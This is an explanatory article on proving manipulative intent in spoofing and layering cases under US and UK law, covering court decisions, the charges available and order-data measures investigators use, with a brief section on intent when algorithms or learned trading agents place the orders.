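# Proving manipulative intent when trading decisions are made by algorithms

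## How an order can mislead, and why purpose matters

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places an order intending to cancel it before it trades, usually to get other traders to fill the spoofer's second order on the opposite side of the market. Both the United States and the United Kingdom prohibit it. It is hard to prove because lawful traders also routinely place and cancel orders, and an exchange's records show the orders and their times but not the reasons for them. Automation makes proof harder still. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, treats professional trading without computer algorithms as the exception. The intent to be proved may therefore belong to a person trading manually or to whoever specified a program, and if the program's behaviour came from training, it may be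 hard to say that anyone had that intent.

### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A buy order is a bid and a sell order is an offer. Most of them are limit orders, which commit their owner to trade up to a stated quantity at a stated price or better. The best price on each side, the highest bid or the lowest offer, is the touch, and the gap between the two is the spread. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks. An invented book for a bond future, with quantities in lots (single contracts), might look like this:

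| Price | Bids (lots) | Offers (lots) |
|---|---|---|
| 142.52 | | 60 |
| 142.51 | | 45 |
| 142.50 | | 20 |
| 142.49 | 25 | |
| 142.48 | 40 | |
| 142.47 | 55 | |

A trader who wants to sell 30 lots immediately can sell 25 to buyers bidding 142.49 and the last five at 142.48. A trader willing to wait can post an offer at 142.50 and hope for the extra tick. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025), a paper on high-frequency trading, uses the usual names, calling the first trader a taker and the second a maker. The taker is sure of a trade, while the maker gets a better price if the order fills. An order fills, wholly or partly, when somebody trades against it. Until then, its owner can cancel it or change its price. On many exchanges, the earliest order at a given price fills first, which gives traders a reason to join the queue early and leave it if the market changes.

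Traders who don't want to reveal their size can use an iceberg order, which shows only part of its quantity. When the visible part trades, the next part appears. Market participants know that such hidden volume exists. But in *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez & Ors v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), a case about three London traders in Italian government bond futures, the Upper Tribunal found that participants still generally took the shape of the visible book to reflect real supply and demand, an assumption that spoofing depends on.

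### One cycle, second by second

One of the three was Diego Urra, who ran the European government bond desk at Mizuho International, a subsidiary of the Japanese bank. On 7 June 2016, at 15:31:07, he entered an iceberg order to sell 40 lots at the best bid price, showing nine lots at a time. Eighteen lots sold almost instantly, and the other 22 became the best offer. On the price scale of the table above, they were offered at 142.50, and the best bid was now 142.49. Nobody bought them for about eleven seconds.

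At 15:31:18 Urra entered a bid for 444 lots at 142.48 on the same scale, one tick below the best bid, with the whole quantity visible. His sell order began to fill again within 0.2 seconds, and the last of the 22 lots had sold within about a second. At 15:31:20 he cancelled the bid, and none of the 444 lots had traded.

One tick on one lot was worth €10, so with the usual one-tick spread, selling the last 22 lots to the best bidder would have cost him only €220. If the large bid had been completely filled, he would have owned 444 lots and lost €4,440 for every tick the price fell.

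A bid can influence other traders even if they have no need to trade with it. The regulator's expert, Stephen Creaturo, explained that traders compare the visible volume on the two sides to guess where the price will go next. Heavy bidding suggests demand and a coming rise. High-frequency trading algorithms, which are designed to profit from moves of a tick or two, are especially sensitive, and even a small imbalance can make them start buying. In the invented book, 120 lots of bids face 125 lots of offers. An extra 444 lots at 142.48 turns that into 564 against 125, and a trader who takes the bids as real demand will pay 142.50 now for fear of paying 142.51 a moment later. The large bid can have this effect without being at the best price. One tick behind, it still adds to the visible volume, but the bids at the better price have to trade before it does.

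The traders' expert, Andrew Kasapis, thought the market was so liquid that orders of this kind would have no influence. The Upper Tribunal disagreed, mainly because the orders were very large compared with the volume visible at the time. The three traders accepted the details of what they had done but said they had wanted the large orders to trade. Urra said he was trying to find other dealers who had big hidden positions to offset. The fourteen-day hearing was largely about whether to believe explanations like this, and the Upper Tribunal did not believe them.

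Layering is spoofing with several orders stacked at different prices instead of one large order. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, US appeals judge Ripple (2017) gave the example of a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the market stands at $3.05. The trader enters large sell orders at $3.04, then $3.03, and so on, until the market looks full of sellers and the price reaches $3.00. The trader's small buy order then fills, and the trader cancels the large sell orders within milliseconds. This version is riskier than Urra's because each new offer undercuts the market and becomes first in line to trade, so the trader has to be quick. Rule-makers rarely treat the difference as important. CME Group's *Examples of Disruptive Practices Prohibited*, training material from the large Chicago derivatives exchange operator, covers one large order and several smaller ones adding up to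 a large size in the same example.

### Why a cancellation proves little

A record like Urra's needs further explanation because honest traders also cancel nearly all their orders. *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior* puts cancellations at 5% of orders in 1990 and at more than 94% in its own data for 2018, when about half of all quotes lasted less than half a second. *Trade to Order Volume Ratios* (2013), by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers late 2012 to mid-2013. On average, between 3.2% and 3.7% of the displayed order volume in company stocks ended in a trade, compared with less than 0.25% for exchange-traded products, such as funds that track a basket of shares. The SEC staff suggested an innocent reason for the gap, which is that a fund's fair price changes whenever the price of something in its basket does, so traders have to keep replacing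 their orders in the fund even when nobody is trading it.

Market makers, firms that quote prices to buy and sell and earn the spread, have the same problem all day. *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid-Ask Spreads* (2021) presents their side. Its publisher, Citadel Securities, is a market maker with an obvious interest, but the mechanism is sound. A limit order in effect gives everyone else an option, because if the price moves and the order stays where it was, somebody faster will trade against it at the old price. So when a market maker's offer fills, it may want to raise both its quotes, which means cancelling the bid that did not trade. One of the two orders has then been cancelled, a 50% cancellation rate, and every price move without a trade pushes the rate higher.

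Citadel Securities also cites a US pilot that was close to an experiment. Regulators widened the minimum price step for some smaller companies' shares from one cent to five, which reduced the need to reprice orders by small amounts. Cancellation messages in those shares fell by about 20% relative to a control group, then rose again when the pilot ended.

Quick cancellation is no better a sign of guilt. In *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026), the median cancelled order in the largest size group had lasted about 3 seconds if it fitted the paper's marker of active high-frequency trading, and 36 seconds if it didn't. The paper links quick cancellation to updating quotes and avoiding trades with better-informed counterparties.

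CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026), the exchange operator's current notice on the subject, allows a trader to cancel a genuine order after a perceived change in circumstances. A trader may also bid for 100 lots while offering only 10, although this looks as lopsided as a spoofer's orders. Iceberg orders are acceptable in themselves, as are orders spread across several prices to gain a place in the queue. All of these practices are prohibited if the trader's purpose was to mislead. An order can break the rules however long it stayed in the book, and even if it was partially filled.

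Coscia's lawyers argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. Judge Ripple wrote that the difference lay in what the trader intended when placing the order. A lawful order may carry conditions, such as that it be filled completely and immediately or not at all, but the trader wants it to trade if those conditions are met, whereas a spoofer never wants the large order to trade. A market maker may know that a given quote will probably be cancelled without intending that result.

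### Two sellers at £10

In *Burford Capital v London Stock Exchange* (2020), an English High Court case about suspected manipulation of Burford's own shares, Mr Justice Andrew Baker compared two imaginary sellers in a passage that the Upper Tribunal later quoted. The first wants to sell at £10, offers at that price, finds no takers and withdraws the offer because he will not accept less. The second makes and withdraws the same offer, but he has no intention of selling at £10 and makes it to start a price trend or make one worse. Their behaviour looks identical to an observer, so judging by appearances alone would make both guilty or both innocent. The judge thought it clear that the first is innocent and the second guilty. The second seller's offer is misleading because it signals a wish to sell at £10 that he does not have.

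Baker applied the same reasoning to repeated behaviour. An expert witness, Professor Mitts, had treated rapid, repeated placing and cancelling of orders as strong evidence that a trader meant to manipulate the price. Baker thought this was plainly wrong. Someone selling a falling share might place, cancel and replace orders many times to get a decent average price, and intend every order to trade. At most, he said, Mitts's reasoning might support a narrower claim about short sellers (who profit when a price falls) repeatedly placing and cancelling orders above the best offer.

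That narrower claim is more useful to an investigator. A pattern is stronger evidence when the surrounding circumstances make an innocent explanation unlikely. The example of the two sellers at £10 includes no such circumstances, so nobody can tell them apart. Urra's 444-lot bid coincided with a stalled sell order on the other side of the book and disappeared about a second after that order filled.

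### Where the human decision comes in

In both of those examples a person chose each order. When someone trades from a screen, they decide every price, size and cancellation, and the question is what they had in mind at, say, 15:31:18. Even then, software does part of the work, as when Urra's system sent out successive slices of his iceberg order. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program determines any aspect of an order other than where to send it, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves the order before it goes out. A click may therefore show only that somebody approved an order, not who or what chose its terms.

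People make their decisions about a rule-based algorithm when they write its conditions for placing and cancelling orders, set the numbers in those conditions and switch the program on. They may not be thinking about any particular order when the program sends it. The conditions can still reveal a purpose, as they did in the case of Coscia, whose program cancelled its large orders once the small ones had filled.

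A learned trading agent gets its behaviour from training, so nobody writes the rule that leads to a particular order. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out orders, usually in a simulated market, and training adjusts it to increase a score called the reward function, which might be profit. The result is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to the order it places. People choose the training data, the reward function and the range of orders the agent can place, and they write its instructions if it is built on a language model. They also decide when to deploy it and when to retrain it. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again.

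Trading agents that learn their strategies can also have innocent reasons to cancel orders. The market-making agent in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cancels its resting orders immediately after each trading decision because it could not otherwise move volume to a new price level. An agent that had learned to profit from lopsided order books might also cancel a large share of its orders, and its programmers might be unable to explain any single order.

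Proving purpose starts with the charge, because charges differ in the state of mind they require. The next step is to measure the suspect's fills and cancellations, compare them with other traders', and check whether ordinary market making could have produced the same pattern. If a program placed the orders, its conditions and the instructions given to its programmer may be more direct evidence than the trading. The intent must also belong to someone the law can hold responsible, whether a trader, programmer, firm or broker. A learned agent's order flow can be measured in the same way, but there may be no written rule to read and no person who meant the orders to mislead. Investigators then have to rely on training records, experiments on what such agents learn, and counterfactual tests, which change one feature of a situation to see whether the agent's order changes. If this evidence points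 to manipulation, the question of who, if anyone, is liable must still be settled.

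## The state of mind each US and UK charge requires

If Urra had placed his 444-lot bid on a Chicago exchange, the American authorities could have brought several charges, each requiring a different state of mind. For spoofing, they would have had to prove that he meant to cancel the bid, and for price manipulation, that he meant to create an artificial price. Under the general anti-fraud rules, it would have been enough to prove that he ignored an obvious danger of deceiving people. The British charges are divided differently, and one of them does not require any intent to mislead.

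American lawyers call the required state of mind scienter. It ranges from recklessness (acting despite an obvious or known risk of the forbidden result) to specific intent (aiming at that result). A regulator in a civil case must show that its account is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. According to the law firm King & Spalding's guide, *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the SEC and FINRA (the brokerage industry's own regulator) can bring civil cases, and the Department of Justice can bring criminal ones. Broadly, the CFTC deals with futures and swaps and the SEC with shares and other securities.

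### The American ban on spoofing

Congress banned spoofing by name in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The provision, 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C), applies to trading on futures and swaps exchanges. The current text, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

The same paragraph of the statute prohibits two other practices. One is buying above the lowest offer or selling below the highest bid, which is a violation regardless of the trader's state of mind. The other is trading with intentional or reckless disregard for orderly execution during the closing period. Congress therefore knew how to include recklessness and did not do so for spoofing. The CFTC's guidance on the paragraph, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), likewise excludes reckless trading from the spoofing ban because the ban requires an intent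 to cancel.

Recklessness would also be a poor test for this conduct, because market makers know they will probably cancel most of their quotes. If awareness of that risk were enough for liability, their ordinary business would be illegal.

Firms that commented on the draft guidance wanted more protection than this. Two trade bodies jointly argued that unless the ban also required intent to manipulate, it would catch legitimate practices that look exactly like spoofing from the outside. The CFTC refused because the statute contains no such requirement. An energy company asked the CFTC to exempt any order that the market could have traded against, however briefly. The CFTC did not adopt this exemption, which would have excused almost every spoofer because a visible order can trade until its owner cancels it.

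The trade bodies also raised the case of a hedger who orders more than they need, to be sure of getting enough, and cancels the rest. The CFTC accepted that cancelling a partly filled order in good faith is lawful, but it would not treat a partial fill as an automatic defence. A trader who meant to cancel the entire order may still have spoofed even if part of it was filled first. The CFTC considers a trader's habits and fills as evidence, but a single order placed with the prohibited intent is enough to establish spoofing.

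Whether a spoofer must also want to move the market is less clear than the CFTC's answer suggests. The leading recent decision is *United States v. Smith* (2025), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago that had earlier upheld Coscia's conviction. The court described the key question as whether the trader placed an order intending to cancel it "in order to manipulate the market". The statutory definition does not include the quoted words. The difference hardly matters in an episode like Urra's, because a trader who never wanted the large bid to trade must have wanted it there for its effect. It could matter to someone who places and removes an order only to time the exchange's response. That trader has spoofed on the CFTC's reading, but perhaps not on the Seventh Circuit's wording.

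### When the plan to cancel has a condition

Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak traded precious metals futures at JPMorgan and entered their orders by hand. At their trial, the government presented 100 episodes in which Smith's alleged spoof orders had a fill rate of 0.18%, compared with 79.11% for his orders on the other side. Nowak's figures were 0.22% and 90.11%. Three former colleagues who had admitted to spoofing testified that Smith had also spoofed, and two of them implicated Nowak as well. One recalled Smith complaining when the market traded against his large orders. The two men disputed the intent behind their trading but did not seriously dispute that it looked like spoofing.

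On appeal they argued that spoofing requires an unconditional intent to cancel. They said the evidence showed at most that they planned to cancel the large order if the small one filled, which left open the possibility that the large order would trade.

The Seventh Circuit was impatient with this argument. The trial judge had told the jury that the purpose had to be unconditional, and the jury had convicted anyway. The appeal judges thought the word "unconditional" added nothing, because intent is measured when the order is placed, and a trader who is willing to trade on some condition does not at that moment intend to cancel. Waiting to cancel until the small order had filled was the whole point of spoofing.

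The argument conflates two different plans. One trader may be content to own the large position but no longer want it once the small order has filled, so whether that trader cancels depends on the fill. A spoofer plans from the start to cancel the large order and uses the fill only to decide when. Both may cancel at the same instant, so timing alone cannot distinguish them. Their behavior when the small order fails to fill, or when the large one starts to trade, reveals more about their plans, which is why Smith's complaints were useful to the prosecution.

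The defendants also objected that the evidence of their state of mind was all circumstantial. The Seventh Circuit replied that direct evidence of intent is often unattainable and that a jury may infer intent from the scheme itself. But the court asked only whether any rational jury could have convicted, a test it called nearly insurmountable for a defendant. It did not hold that fill rates like these always prove intent. The trial jury took more than a week, reported a deadlock before reaching its verdict and acquitted both men of conspiracy.

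### Rules that reach recklessness

CFTC Rule 180.1 came out of the same reform as the spoofing ban. It prohibits anyone from intentionally or recklessly using a manipulative scheme, making a materially misleading statement or engaging in a practice that operates as a fraud, in connection with swaps, futures or commodities. The CFTC modelled it on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers securities and which appeals courts have long interpreted to include reckless conduct.

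Recklessness in this sense is much worse than carelessness. The CFTC collected several judicial definitions in its 2013 guidance. In *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (1977), the Seventh Circuit required an extreme departure from ordinary care that created a danger of misleading buyers or sellers, one the defendant knew about or could not have missed. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, put more weight on the defendant's own state of mind in *SEC v. Platforms Wireless* (2010), requiring deliberate or conscious recklessness. A defendant in California can therefore argue that they were unaware of the danger, although an obvious danger would be good evidence that they were aware of it.

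Rules that accept recklessness are more useful against someone who did not form the plan, because it is hard to be reckless about one's own intention to cancel. A trader might buy a program, see it cancel its large orders every time its small ones fill, and carry on without asking why. It could be difficult to prove that this trader intended to cancel any particular order, but it might be easier to prove that they ignored an obvious danger of deceiving the market. There must still be a deception, and there is none if the program's large orders were really there to trade.

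Both the SEC and private investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, and a criminal case under either rule requires proof that the violation was wilful. The SEC can also use section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which has a stricter test because it requires a purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. Parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act have a looser test, and the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough for them.

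### Price manipulation and the meaning of "artificial"

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on futures, prohibits manipulating a price but does not define manipulation. The courts require proof that the accused was able to influence the price, that an artificial price existed, that the accused caused it, and that the accused specifically intended to cause it. An artificial price is one that does not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand. Attempted manipulation requires only the same intent and some step towards carrying it out.

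The CFTC lost *CFTC v. Wilson* because it did not prove that the defendants had caused, or intended to cause, an "artificial" price. Don Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, held a large position in an interest rate swap contract that hardly anybody traded. With no trades, the daily settlement price depended on the bids standing in a short window in the afternoon. DRW repeatedly placed bids in that window, which raised the settlement price and so the value of its position. Wilson admitted that he had wanted to move the price.

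After a bench trial, Judge Richard Sullivan found for Wilson and DRW in 2018. Anyone could have sold to DRW at the prices it was bidding, and DRW wanted to buy because it thought the contract was worth more. The judge held that intending to affect a price is not the same as intending to create an artificial one. Under the CFTC's theory, any price that someone moved on purpose was artificial, which would make the artificial-price requirement redundant.

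Goelman, in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, saw the ruling as a further obstacle to manipulation cases. Goelman headed CFTC enforcement when the case went to trial and was not a neutral observer, but the point holds for cases about bids that the bidder would honour. Spoofing is different because a bid that the bidder never wants to trade is not legitimate demand. The prosecutor may not even need to prove that a price was artificial. In *Smith*, the Seventh Circuit treated a knowing violation of the spoofing ban as attempted price manipulation, so proof of the intent to cancel covered both charges.

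### Spoofing as fraud

Federal prosecutors can also charge spoofing as wire fraud, under 18 U.S.C. 1343, or as commodities fraud, under section 1348. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception, and commodities fraud is the equivalent offence for futures. Both require an intent to defraud. Wire fraud also covers trading from before the 2010 ban, so a jury could convict Smith's former colleague Christopher Jordan, whose trading at JPMorgan and then Credit Suisse had ended by August 2010. Wire fraud was the only charge he faced at his own trial.

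All three men argued that spoofing is not fraud. They said anyone who filled their small orders got the agreed deal, a real futures contract at the stated price. In their view, the deception concerned only supply and demand and was like bluffing about one's position in a negotiation, which is lawful. Several appeals courts had indeed held that fraud requires a lie about an essential element of the bargain.

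The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), while the three men were waiting for their decision. The defendant in *Kousisis* had won contracts to paint two projects in Philadelphia by promising to get supplies from a disadvantaged business, but he only passed payments through it. The Court upheld his fraud convictions because a material lie had tricked the state's transport department into a contract that required it to pay money. The department did not need to have suffered an economic loss.

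The Seventh Circuit applied *Kousisis* to spoofing and rejected the essential-element argument, adding that it would have failed even without that decision. Someone who bluffs in a negotiation deceives the other party, whereas a spoofer deceives the whole market by letting it believe an order is meant to be filled while intending to cancel it.

Jordan's own appeal was about good faith. He had told an FBI agent that he placed large orders he intended to cancel, to mislead the market, but that he did not think he was doing anything wrong. The trial judge kept the second statement from the jury and refused to instruct jurors that someone acting in good faith lacks the intent to defraud.

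The Seventh Circuit upheld both rulings. A defendant who did not know that spoofing was illegal has made a mistake of law, which is no defence to wire fraud. The court thought the good-faith instruction unnecessary because the prosecution already has to prove a lack of good faith. Trial judges may still give the instruction, but a defendant cannot show that leaving it out made the trial unfair. Quinn Emanuel's *the white collar appeal seventh circuit holds spoofing is fraud* concludes that a refusal to give it is now effectively unreviewable, which is a fair reading for wire fraud cases in that circuit.

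In practice, a trader can argue in their defence that they wanted the order to trade, but not that they thought their conduct was allowed. Jordan tried the first defence in 2010, when he swore to the CFTC that he had never placed an order he did not intend to execute. The prosecution used that testimony against him.

The CFTC's parallel civil case against Smith and Nowak ended with consent judgments on 22 December 2025, according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*. Smith must pay $200,000, and a court order permanently bars him from spoofing. Criminal cases have continued since then. Appel (2026) reported one in June 2026, in *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing*.

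### The British civil charge

The British civil charge begins with an order's effect on the market. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) brings the charge, and can either decide the case itself or ask the High Court to impose a penalty. If the FCA decides the case, the accused can take it to the Upper Tribunal for a complete rehearing. In either the tribunal or the court, the FCA must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, which means "more likely than not".

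Urra's trading in June and July 2016 fell under two sets of rules. Until 2 July, section 118(5) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 covered orders that gave, or were likely to give, a false or misleading impression of the supply of, demand for or price of an investment. Articles 12 and 15 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation replaced it from 3 July, with "signals" in place of "impression". The Upper Tribunal treated the essential ingredient as the same under both. Britain kept a version of the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU.

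Article 12 mentions computer trading but sets no separate or easier mental test for it. Its list of manipulative behaviour includes placing, changing or cancelling orders by any means, "such as algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies", if this has a misleading effect and, for example, makes genuine orders harder to identify. The article defines the offence in terms of signals, but an EU regulation that supplements it refers to the trader's intention when describing spoofing and layering. The trader places large or multiple orders, often away from the best bid or offer, in order to trade on the other side of the order book, and then removes those orders, having never intended to execute them.

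Both regimes make an exception for traders who had legitimate reasons, but only if their conduct also conformed with an accepted market practice. Article 13 of the regulation sets out a formal procedure for establishing such practices, and under Article 12 the trader must show that the exception applies. Honest traders who cancel orders seldom need the exception, because the signal their orders gave was true when they sent it.

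### Reconciling *Da Vinci* and *Burford*

Two High Court decisions appear to conflict on intent. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest* (2015), a layering case under section 118, Mr Justice Snowden held that the FCA does not have to show that a trader intended to manipulate the market. Yet in *Burford*, Mr Justice Baker distinguished between his two sellers at £10 by what each intended.

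The two judges were talking about different intentions. Baker needed to know whether the trader wanted the order to trade, because that determines whether the signal is true. Snowden had ruled that the FCA need not prove that the trader also wanted to mislead other people.

Baker made this reconciliation himself. He took the proper lesson of *Da Vinci* to be that a guilty seller has no defence in saying that he did not realise he was sending a false signal or did not mean to manipulate anybody. He also pointed out that Snowden had made a finding about purpose, namely that the *Da Vinci* traders did not really want to buy or sell as their orders indicated, and had meant to move the price and draw in other people's orders.

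The Upper Tribunal read the two decisions together in 2025. It treated the signal an order gives, or is likely to give, as an objective question, and answered it from the size of the orders and the state of the order book. Whether the signal was false may depend on what the trader actually intended, because an order can be unlikely to trade and still be genuine. In *Burford*, Baker had accepted that a seller might place an offer when no sensible person would expect a buyer. He treated the low chance of finding a buyer as evidence about whether the offer was genuine, to be weighed with the rest of the circumstances.

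American and British law differ slightly on the state of mind required behind a spoofer's large order. The American ban requires an intent to cancel, while the British test is whether the trader wanted to trade. Someone who posts an order without caring whether it fills has no intent to cancel, so has not spoofed under American law. It is less clear whether that order gives a false signal under British law. Baker did not discuss such a trader, and the Upper Tribunal did not have to, because it found that Urra and his colleagues did not intend to trade their large orders.

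### Why dishonesty matters only for the sanction

The Upper Tribunal found that each of the three traders knew the large orders were likely to influence other people's trading, knew the orders gave a false impression of supply or demand, and intended to give that impression. Market abuse could be proved without these findings. It was enough that the orders were likely to signal real supply or demand and that the traders did not intend them to execute. The additional findings supported the FCA's separate allegation that the traders had been dishonest.

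Dishonesty has its own two-part test, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). The judges first establish what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, and then ask whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest, even if the person did not think it was. The FCA had banned the three men from working in regulated finance on the ground that their dishonesty meant they were not fit and proper, and the Upper Tribunal let the bans stand.

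State of mind also affects the size of a fine. For an individual who commits market abuse at work, the FCA normally starts from 0% to 40% of the person's income, depending on which of five levels of seriousness applies. Deliberate abuse usually falls in one of the top two levels, while negligence or inadvertence counts towards a lower one. Including inadvertent abuse in the scale is consistent with the rule that the FCA need not prove intent to manipulate.

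Urra's case was at the fourth level, which is 30%. The Upper Tribunal reduced his penalty from £395,500 to £223,400 because it chose to leave out pay he had earned in earlier years. Jorge Lopez Gonzalez had to pay £100,000, and Poojan Sheth, the junior trader, £57,600. The usual minimum for serious abuse is £100,000, but the Tribunal set it aside in Sheth's case in the interests of fairness.

The FCA alleged deliberate and dishonest conduct throughout, and raised recklessness only shortly before the hearing, as something the Upper Tribunal might have to consider if the dishonesty allegation failed. The traders objected, but the Upper Tribunal found the conduct deliberate and so did not rule on the objection. A regulator that is unsure whether it can prove deliberate conduct would do well to plead recklessness from the start.

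### The British criminal offences

The criminal counterpart is in the Financial Services Act 2012, whose offences cover misleading statements (section 89), misleading impressions (section 90) and benchmarks such as reference interest rates (section 91). Spoofing fits section 90 best because a spoofer usually makes no statement in words.

Under section 90, the prosecution must prove that the defendant created a false or misleading impression of the market in an investment, or of its price or value, and intended to create that impression. It must also prove one of two further things. The first is that the defendant intended to induce someone else to trade or to refrain from trading. The second is that the defendant knew the impression was misleading, or was reckless about whether it was, and either intended to cause a gain or loss or was aware that one was likely. Even when the prosecution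 relies on recklessness, it must still prove that the defendant intended to create the impression.

A defendant accused only of inducing others to trade also has a defence that the civil regime lacks. They can escape conviction by showing that they reasonably believed their conduct would not create a false or misleading impression. Baker's guilty seller, who never realised that he was sending a false signal, could therefore be liable to an FCA fine but have a defence to this charge. Offences committed since November 2021 carry a maximum sentence of ten years. The FCA can prosecute, and must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt.

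The Upper Tribunal found that Urra intended to create a false impression and wanted other people to trade with his small orders, which comes close to what section 90 requires. But it made those findings on the balance of probabilities, and a jury would have had to be sure.

The table sets the main charges side by side as they apply to a trader accused of spoofing.

| Charge | Act | State of mind | Standard of proof | Who brings it |
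|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban, 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C) | Bidding or offering on a futures or swaps exchange | Intent, when placing the order, to cancel it before it trades; recklessness is not enough | Civil: more likely than not. Criminal: beyond reasonable doubt | CFTC; Department of Justice for knowing violations |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Deceptive or manipulative conduct connected with futures, swaps or commodities | Intent or recklessness; wilfulness in criminal cases | As above | CFTC; Department of Justice |
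| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Deceptive or manipulative conduct connected with securities | Intent or recklessness; wilfulness in criminal cases | As above | SEC; private investors; Department of Justice |
| US price manipulation | Causing an artificial price, or attempting to | Specific intent to cause an artificial price | As above | CFTC; Department of Justice |
| US wire and commodities fraud | Scheme to get money or property by deception | Intent to defraud; ignorance of the law is no defence | Beyond reasonable doubt | Department of Justice |
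| UK market abuse: section 118, then Articles 12 and 15 | Order giving, or likely to give, a false or misleading signal | No intent to manipulate needed, but falsity can depend on whether the trader meant to trade | Balance of probabilities | FCA |
| UK Financial Services Act 2012, section 90 | Creating a false or misleading impression of a market, price or value | Intent to create the impression, plus either intent to induce trading or knowledge or recklessness about falsity with a view to gain or loss | Beyond reasonable doubt | FCA and other prosecutors |

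## Measuring order flow for signs of purpose

When a charge depends on a trader's intent, order data are often the main evidence. Leonard, Haas and Pegden (2024), in *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations*, give practical reasons for this. A trader who places thousands of orders a day may not remember any one of them, and a guilty trader may lie. There may be no messages, because a person can spoof without telling anybody, but accurate trading data almost always exist. They also warn that patterns resembling spoofing can arise by coincidence in busy trading, particularly when a trader makes markets or runs several strategies at once.

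### From messages to episodes

An exchange's public feed shows the quantity on offer at each price but not who placed the orders. An investigator also needs the exchange's private record of order messages, which lists every order, cancellation and trade with the trader's identifier and flags iceberg orders. Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor, used both kinds of data as the CFTC's expert in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, a 2016 case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Igor Oystacher was a Chicago futures trader who entered his orders by hand. Bessembinder analysed 85,110 of Oystacher's orders and more than 151 million records of market data, from 62 trading days in six markets.

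The next step is to rebuild the order book. A program goes through the messages in sequence, adding each new order at its price and subtracting whatever trades or disappears. It can then show the book that other traders saw at any moment, and the suspect's share of it. The hidden part of an iceberg order has to be counted separately, since it could not have misled anyone. Timestamps also need some tolerance, because two actions that began with one click may be recorded a millisecond apart. Bessembinder treated actions within five milliseconds of each other as simultaneous.

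The investigator must then divide the trading into episodes. Bessembinder looked for "flips", in which a trader cancels an order and, within five milliseconds, enters one on the opposite side at the same price or a better one. Terrence Hendershott, an expert on market structure, used "loops" in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al* (2019), a New York case about layering by Avalon, a foreign day-trading firm. A loop was a group of buy and sell orders in one stock that had all traded or been cancelled within 60 seconds. He kept only loops with at least twice as many visible orders, and twice as many shares, on one side as on the other.

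Neither method would have found Urra's 444-lot cycle. His sell order was already in the book when he cancelled the bid, so there was no flip, and he had one order on each side, so there was no two-to-one imbalance in order count. An investigator has to suspect a particular scheme before writing a definition that covers it.

### The measures and their innocent causes

In the table, "large" refers to the orders under suspicion and "opposite" to the same trader's orders on the other side of the book.

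| Measure | Formula | What suggests spoofing | Innocent behaviour with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill rate by size | Contracts traded ÷ contracts entered, for each size group | Large orders hardly ever trade and small ones usually do | Waiting at a less competitive price; frequent repricing |
| Order-to-fill ratio | Contracts entered ÷ contracts traded | A high ratio for large orders only | Market making |
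| Overlap | Large orders live at the same time as an opposite order ÷ all large orders | Large orders almost never appear alone | Quoting both sides |
| Time live | Time of cancellation − time of entry | Large orders last much less time than the trader's other orders | Fast updating; orders meant to fill at once or not at all |
| Delay after opposite fill | Time of large cancellation − time of last opposite fill | Short delays, again and again | Repricing both quotes after a trade |
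| Distance from the touch | Bids: (best bid − order price) ÷ tick. Offers: (order price − best offer) ÷ tick | Large orders sit further back than opposite ones | Holding out for a better price; joining a queue early |
| Iceberg use | Iceberg orders ÷ all orders, on each side | Large orders fully visible, small ones partly hidden | Hiding only the business that is most sensitive |
| Side switching | Cancellations followed at once by an opposite order ÷ all cancellations | Far more switching than other traders do | A change of view; software that stops traders trading with themselves |

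The order-to-fill ratio is the reciprocal of the fill rate, so an investigator who presents both has only one piece of evidence. The fill rate also depends on whether it counts orders or contracts. If a trader fills nine orders of 10 lots and cancels one of 500, the fill rate is 90% by number of orders but only 15% by volume.

Overlap means little without the size of the orders, because every market maker has orders on both sides. The trader's own imbalance is more useful. It is the difference between the quantities on the two sides divided by their total. When Urra had 444 lots to buy and 22 to sell, his imbalance was 422 ÷ 466, or 91%. Another useful measure is the size of the large order divided by the quantity already visible at its price or better. In the invented order book used earlier, 65 lots of bids stood at 142.48 or higher, so Urra's bid would have been nearly seven times as big.

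The time orders stay live is hard to compare because some orders trade, and nobody knows how long their owners would otherwise have left them in the book. Statisticians call this censoring. The usual remedy is to calculate, for each second after placement, the chance that an order still in the book is cancelled.

Distance from the best price can mislead in either direction. Oystacher's suspect orders were on average within about a quarter of a tick of the best price, so a search for orders placed far from it would have missed him. He placed them behind other traders' orders and, in the episodes the CFTC charged, cancelled them within a second. Unlike Urra, he cancelled first and immediately afterwards traded on the opposite side, so measuring the delay between an opposite fill and a cancellation would not have identified him.

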